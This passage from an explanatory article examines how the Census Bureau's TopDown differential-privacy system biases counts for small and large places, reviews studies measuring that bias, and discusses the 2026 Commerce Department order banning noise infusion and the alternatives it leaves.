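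Steed and colleagues recommend reforming the funding formulas. In *Policy Impacts of Statistical Uncertainty and Privacy*, a talk on the study, Steed said that such reforms can reduce the unequal effects of both data error and privacy protection. The projection onto simplex mechanism is a narrower reform. It changes the shares only when at least one of them is negative. Poverty counts are never negative before noise is added, so the mechanism would not reduce the errors already in the data.

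## What the results mean for the United States census

The 2021 and 2022 papers use census data but model a much simpler release than the census. The Census Bureau's 2020 system, the TopDown algorithm, adjusts billions of linked counts, so only some of the papers' theorems apply to it directly. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the bureau, banned the random noise that the system depends on.

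### How the TopDown algorithm works

*The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) describes the algorithm's two phases in detail. In the measurement phase, the algorithm adds noise to counts at six geographic levels: nation, state, county, tract, block group and block. The median tract has about 4,000 residents and the median populated block has 23. At each level it measures several tables, from total population to a full breakdown by race, ethnicity, voting age and type of residence.

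The estimation phase turns these measurements into consistent counts, starting with the nation. The algorithm finds the non-negative table that best fits the noisy national measurements, giving more weight to those with less noise, and then rounds it to whole numbers. It then fixes this table and repeats both steps for the states, whose tables must add up to the national one, and so on down to the blocks.

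The noise follows a discrete Gaussian distribution, a whole-number version of the bell curve. The bureau first used a whole-number version of Laplace noise, but the discrete Gaussian gave more accurate results in tests at a comparable privacy loss. The bureau adds no noise to state populations, the number of housing units in each block, or the number and type of occupied group quarters, such as prisons and dormitories.

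For the redistricting tables, the algorithm estimates 2,016 categories of people in each of 5.9 million blocks, or almost 12 billion counts. The country has about 330 million residents, so at least 97 percent of the true counts are zero. Forbidding negative numbers biases these zero counts upward the most. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 2,000 empty categories and setting the negative results to zero would raise their total from zero to about 8,000 people.

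Abowd and colleagues ran into this problem during development. When the algorithm fitted population totals and detailed tables together, the totals came out less accurate than their noisy measurements should have allowed. The team therefore made the algorithm work in several passes, estimating total populations first and then keeping to those estimates while fitting the detailed tables. This also reduces the upward bias in empty categories.

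The bureau could have avoided most of this bias by allowing negative counts, but its tabulation software works from a list with one record per person, which can't represent negative or fractional counts. Abowd and colleagues say that the bias comes entirely from post-processing and that controlling it was the hardest part of building the system.

They also reply that older methods have the same fault. Suppression, which withholds small counts, and swapping, which exchanges the records of similar households in different blocks, can both cause systematic bias. The comparison with swapping, which the bureau used from 1990 to 2010, is only a partial defence, because the 2010 version left the total and voting-age population of every block unchanged. It could bias counts by race but not those two figures.

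### Which theorems carry over

The post-processing theorem covers everything that TopDown does with the noisy measurements, but not the exact figures, which come from the confidential data. Abowd and colleagues leave these figures out of the privacy accounting because the standard theory provides no way to measure the privacy loss they cause.

Requiring counts to match totals adds no bias by itself in TopDown either, even though the algorithm works one level at a time. Reversing the sign of all the noise reverses the errors in the national table, then the errors in the state tables that must add up to it, and so on down to the blocks. Rounding also adds no bias if the algorithm breaks ties evenly, because reflecting a whole-number table through the true one gives another whole-number table. So the bias must come from the ban on negative counts and similar limits, such as the rule that every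 occupied dormitory has at least one resident.

McGlinchey and Mason's proof that non-negative counts can't all be unbiased applies too, since discrete Gaussian noise can turn any whole number into any other. (The exception is a count that the exact housing figures already force to zero.)

The guarantee that projection reduces total error does not apply to TopDown, because it holds only when the true table satisfies the rules. TopDown makes the county tables add up to the estimated state table, but the true county tables add up to the true state table. Rounding would also break the guarantee.

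The 2021 bound on the size of the bias is useless when the smallest count is zero. Under the 2022 theorem, the smallest place has the highest bias and the largest place the lowest, but the theorem assumes one table with the same noise everywhere. TopDown builds each population from many categories and adjusts the tracts of each county separately, so for the census the theorem only suggests that small places will tend to come out too high and large places too low.

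### What the noisy measurements revealed

An independent test became possible in April 2023, when the bureau released a noisy measurement file, a type of file it had initially refused to publish. The file contains the counts after the first phase, before any adjustment. In *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection*, Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2023) used it with adjusted counts from two separate runs of TopDown on the 2010 census.

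Kenny and colleagues could measure errors in total population exactly, because swapping had left those totals unchanged in the published 2010 figures. The true counts by race are secret, so they subtracted the noisy counts in one run from the adjusted counts in the other. The true counts cancel and the noise averages out over thousands of places, which leaves the average bias.

The table gives the average absolute error in a block's total population. The last two rows are the bureau's estimates of errors that exist before any privacy protection.

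| Source of error | Average size, in people |
|---|---|
| Noisy measurements | 39.1 |
| TopDown, after adjustment | 4.9 |
| Swapping | 0 |
| People missed or wrongly counted | 5.5 |
| Other mistakes, such as a wrong location | 1.5 |

Post-processing cut the error to an eighth of its original size. What remained was still about as large as the ordinary errors of the census, and Kenny and colleagues calculate that TopDown raises the variance of a block's population count by about 75 percent. (This is a rough figure, because they square average errors as if they were standard deviations.)

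The adjusted counts also had the expected bias. TopDown overcounted small blocks, block groups and voting districts by about 2 to 3 people on average, and undercounted large ones. An error of that size is large for the quarter of populated blocks with 8 or fewer residents, but trivial for a town. Among areas that aren't units in TopDown's hierarchy, such as voting districts, it undercounted those that were between 30 and 70 percent non-white by about 1 to 3 people.

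For racial groups, the average biases were close to zero at most levels. But large biases of opposite sign can cancel out in an average over thousands of places, and other evidence in the same paper suggests that they do. The correlation between the two runs' errors in total population was 0.45 for blocks, 0.62 for block groups and 0.57 for towns and cities, whereas errors due purely to chance would be uncorrelated. The correlation was practically zero for tracts, which are among the units that TopDown measures directly.

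Kenny and colleagues square the highest correlation they found between runs, 0.63 for the voting-age population of towns and cities, and conclude that about 40 percent of the variance in the errors is systematic. This is probably too low. If a place's error is a fixed bias plus independent noise on each run, the correlation equals the share of the variance due to bias, which would be about 63 percent. The pattern persists among places with at least 1,000 residents, so it isn't confined to nearly empty ones.

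For counts by race, TopDown and swapping had errors of similar size, typically about 3 people per block. In the largest towns and cities, swapping tended to overcount white residents and undercount Hispanic, Black and Asian residents, and TopDown's average bias there was smaller. So the bureau's reply about older methods holds for race, but swapping was clearly better for total population.

Errors of this size may matter little for drawing electoral districts, which combine many blocks. In *Census TopDown*, Cohen, Duchin and colleagues (2021) ran the algorithm on reconstructed 2010 records for Texas and found that mapmakers could still draw districts with tolerably equal populations. The algorithm at first seemed to weaken the statistical signs of racially polarised voting that courts look for, but the problem nearly vanished when the team left out tiny precincts or weighted precincts by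 votes cast, which analysts have good reason to do anyway.

### Using noise without the adjustment

Publishing the noisy measurements lets users avoid the bias from post-processing and provides the kind of data that the 2022 paper's projection onto simplex mechanism requires. The census files can't provide the poverty counts for Title I, because the decennial census doesn't collect income data, but they could be used in a formula based on headcounts.

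Whether the unadjusted counts are better depends on the use. For the population of a single block, the adjusted count is better. But suppose a researcher adds up small blocks scattered across the country, each of which TopDown overcounts by 2.5 people on average. Over 400 blocks, the bias totals 1,000 people. The noise in the unadjusted counts has a standard deviation of roughly 49 people per block, but only about 980 for the sum. For more than 400 blocks, the unadjusted counts are likely to give the better total.

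Kenny and colleagues likewise warn against using the noisy file as a direct replacement for the published census. Its errors are especially large for Hispanic and multiracial populations, because counting them requires adding up several noisy categories.

Dharangutte, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Integer Subspace Differential Privacy*, take a different approach. They draw the noise for all the counts together and allow only whole-number combinations that leave the required totals unchanged. With true counts of 1, 9 and 90, the noise might be −4, +1 and +3, giving −3, 10 and 93, which still add up to 100. Smaller combinations are more likely than larger ones, and each is exactly as likely as the one with every sign reversed, so every count is unbiased.

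This requires a different privacy guarantee, because ordinary differential privacy compares datasets that differ by one person, and adding a person would change the exact total. Dharangutte and colleagues compare only datasets with the same totals, and let the protection weaken as the datasets differ more. The method also needs a specialised sampling algorithm, because each additional total leaves fewer valid combinations of noise.

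They criticise TopDown because its adjustment makes the errors depend on the confidential counts in ways that are hard to describe. In their method, the noise is independent of the data once the totals are fixed, and its distribution is public. They also write that simple rounding or projection will either violate the totals or introduce bias. That claim is too broad, because projection onto the totals alone does neither, by the 2021 reflection argument.

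The method contributes whole-number counts and a simple description of the error, but it can still produce negative counts, such as the −3 in the example. If an agency set that count to zero and took 3 people from the other counts, the familiar bias would return. The bias would be negligible in county populations, where the true counts are usually far larger than the noise, but not in block tables by race, where most counts are zero.

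### The 2026 ban on noise

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (Department Administrative Order 216-26) took effect on 4 June 2026. It bans the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from using "noise infusion", which it defines as adding random values to entries in a dataset. The agencies must prefer coarsening, which means publishing less detail by rounding, merging groups or giving ranges. They may use suppression only as a last resort.

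The Census Bureau interprets the ban to include swapping and synthetic data, according to its *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, last revised in August 2026, so it can't simply return to its 2010 methods. Products already published, including the 2020 census, stay as they are. The bureau plans to change the American Community Survey, its large annual household survey, gradually by 2029. For the 2030 census, it plans to release demonstration data in mid-2027 and invite public comment.

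The bureau's stated reason is that noise had raised concerns about less accurate and less trustworthy statistics. According to Hart (2026) in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, its leaders also argued at a statisticians' conference in August that users can see the effects of coarsening and suppression more easily than the effects of noise. They admitted that the change has drawbacks, and Michael Hawes, who chaired the session, said that consequences were unavoidable.

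Small places are likely to be harmed most. The North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026) notes that the bureau developed noise methods so that it could publish more data about smaller places and populations. The privacy researcher Desfontaines argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that taking away a tool doesn't remove the trade-off between privacy and useful data. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) complains that the order took effect immediately, without an opportunity for public comment, and overrode the agencies' technical experts.

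It is also unclear whether the permitted methods protect people well enough. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, say that the order moves protection closer to the standards of the 1980 census, which the bureau has called insufficient. For example, if an agency suppresses County A's count of 1 but publishes the other counts, 9 and 90, and the total of 100, anyone can recover the missing count by subtraction. The agency has to suppress a second count, and even then, someone who knows one of the two can work out the other. The protection from added noise weakens more gradually as an attacker learns more.

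### Objections to noise and objections to post-processing

The order doesn't mention post-processing, and the 2021 and 2022 papers don't support its case against noise. The order objects to random error in each count, which is greatest before the counts are adjusted. The papers criticise the adjustment, which reduces the error but makes it favour some places over others. An agency that accepted their findings could publish the noisy counts alongside the adjusted ones, but the order rules this out for new products.

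Banning noise removes the bias that comes from adjusting it, but the methods that replace it can be biased too. If an agency rounds to the nearest 5, a county with 2 centenarians gets a count of 0 in every release, and one with 3 gets a count of 5. Rounding isn't random, so all of its error is bias. The gap in bias between places, as measured by alpha-fairness, can reach 4 people, compared with zero for unadjusted noise. A user might still prefer the rounded counts because they are never wrong by more than 2.

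Random rounding would remove this bias without producing negative counts. For example, a 2 would become 5 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. McGlinchey and Mason's theorem doesn't cover this method, but only because the method isn't differentially private: a published 5 proves that the true count isn't zero. Hart reports that the bureau's July 2026 guidance still allows such rounding if a review committee approves it for the product, but not for the 2030 census.

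Before the order, Zhu, Fioretto and colleagues (2023) had compared noise with older methods in *Privacy and Bias Analysis of Disclosure Avoidance Systems*. They built randomised versions of suppression, swapping and k-anonymity. K-anonymity merges categories so that at least k people share each combination of identifying traits, and suppresses any combinations that are still too small, so it resembles the coarsening preferred under the order. On American Community Survey data, they found that standard differential privacy could be both more accurate and fairer, by the alpha-fairness measure, than these versions at the same privacy levels.

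In their version of suppression, the agency adds noise to a count only to decide whether to publish it. If the noisy count reaches a threshold k, the agency publishes the true count, and otherwise it publishes k/2. The bias is therefore k/2 minus the true count, times the probability of suppression. With a threshold of 10, suppressed counts of 1 and 9 both appear as 5, which is 4 too high for the first and 4 too low for the second. Under the 2026 order, suppression means leaving the number out, so this bias would arise only if users filled the gaps with a guess such as k/2.

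The claim of equal privacy is doubtful for suppression. The guarantee that Zhu and colleagues prove includes a term δ, roughly the probability that the protection fails. Agencies normally want δ to be smaller than one divided by the number of records, but in the theorem it is above 0.75 for any threshold. It is this large because the method publishes the exact count whenever the noisy one passes the threshold. Ordinary suppression has the same weakness, because it gives no protection to people in large groups.
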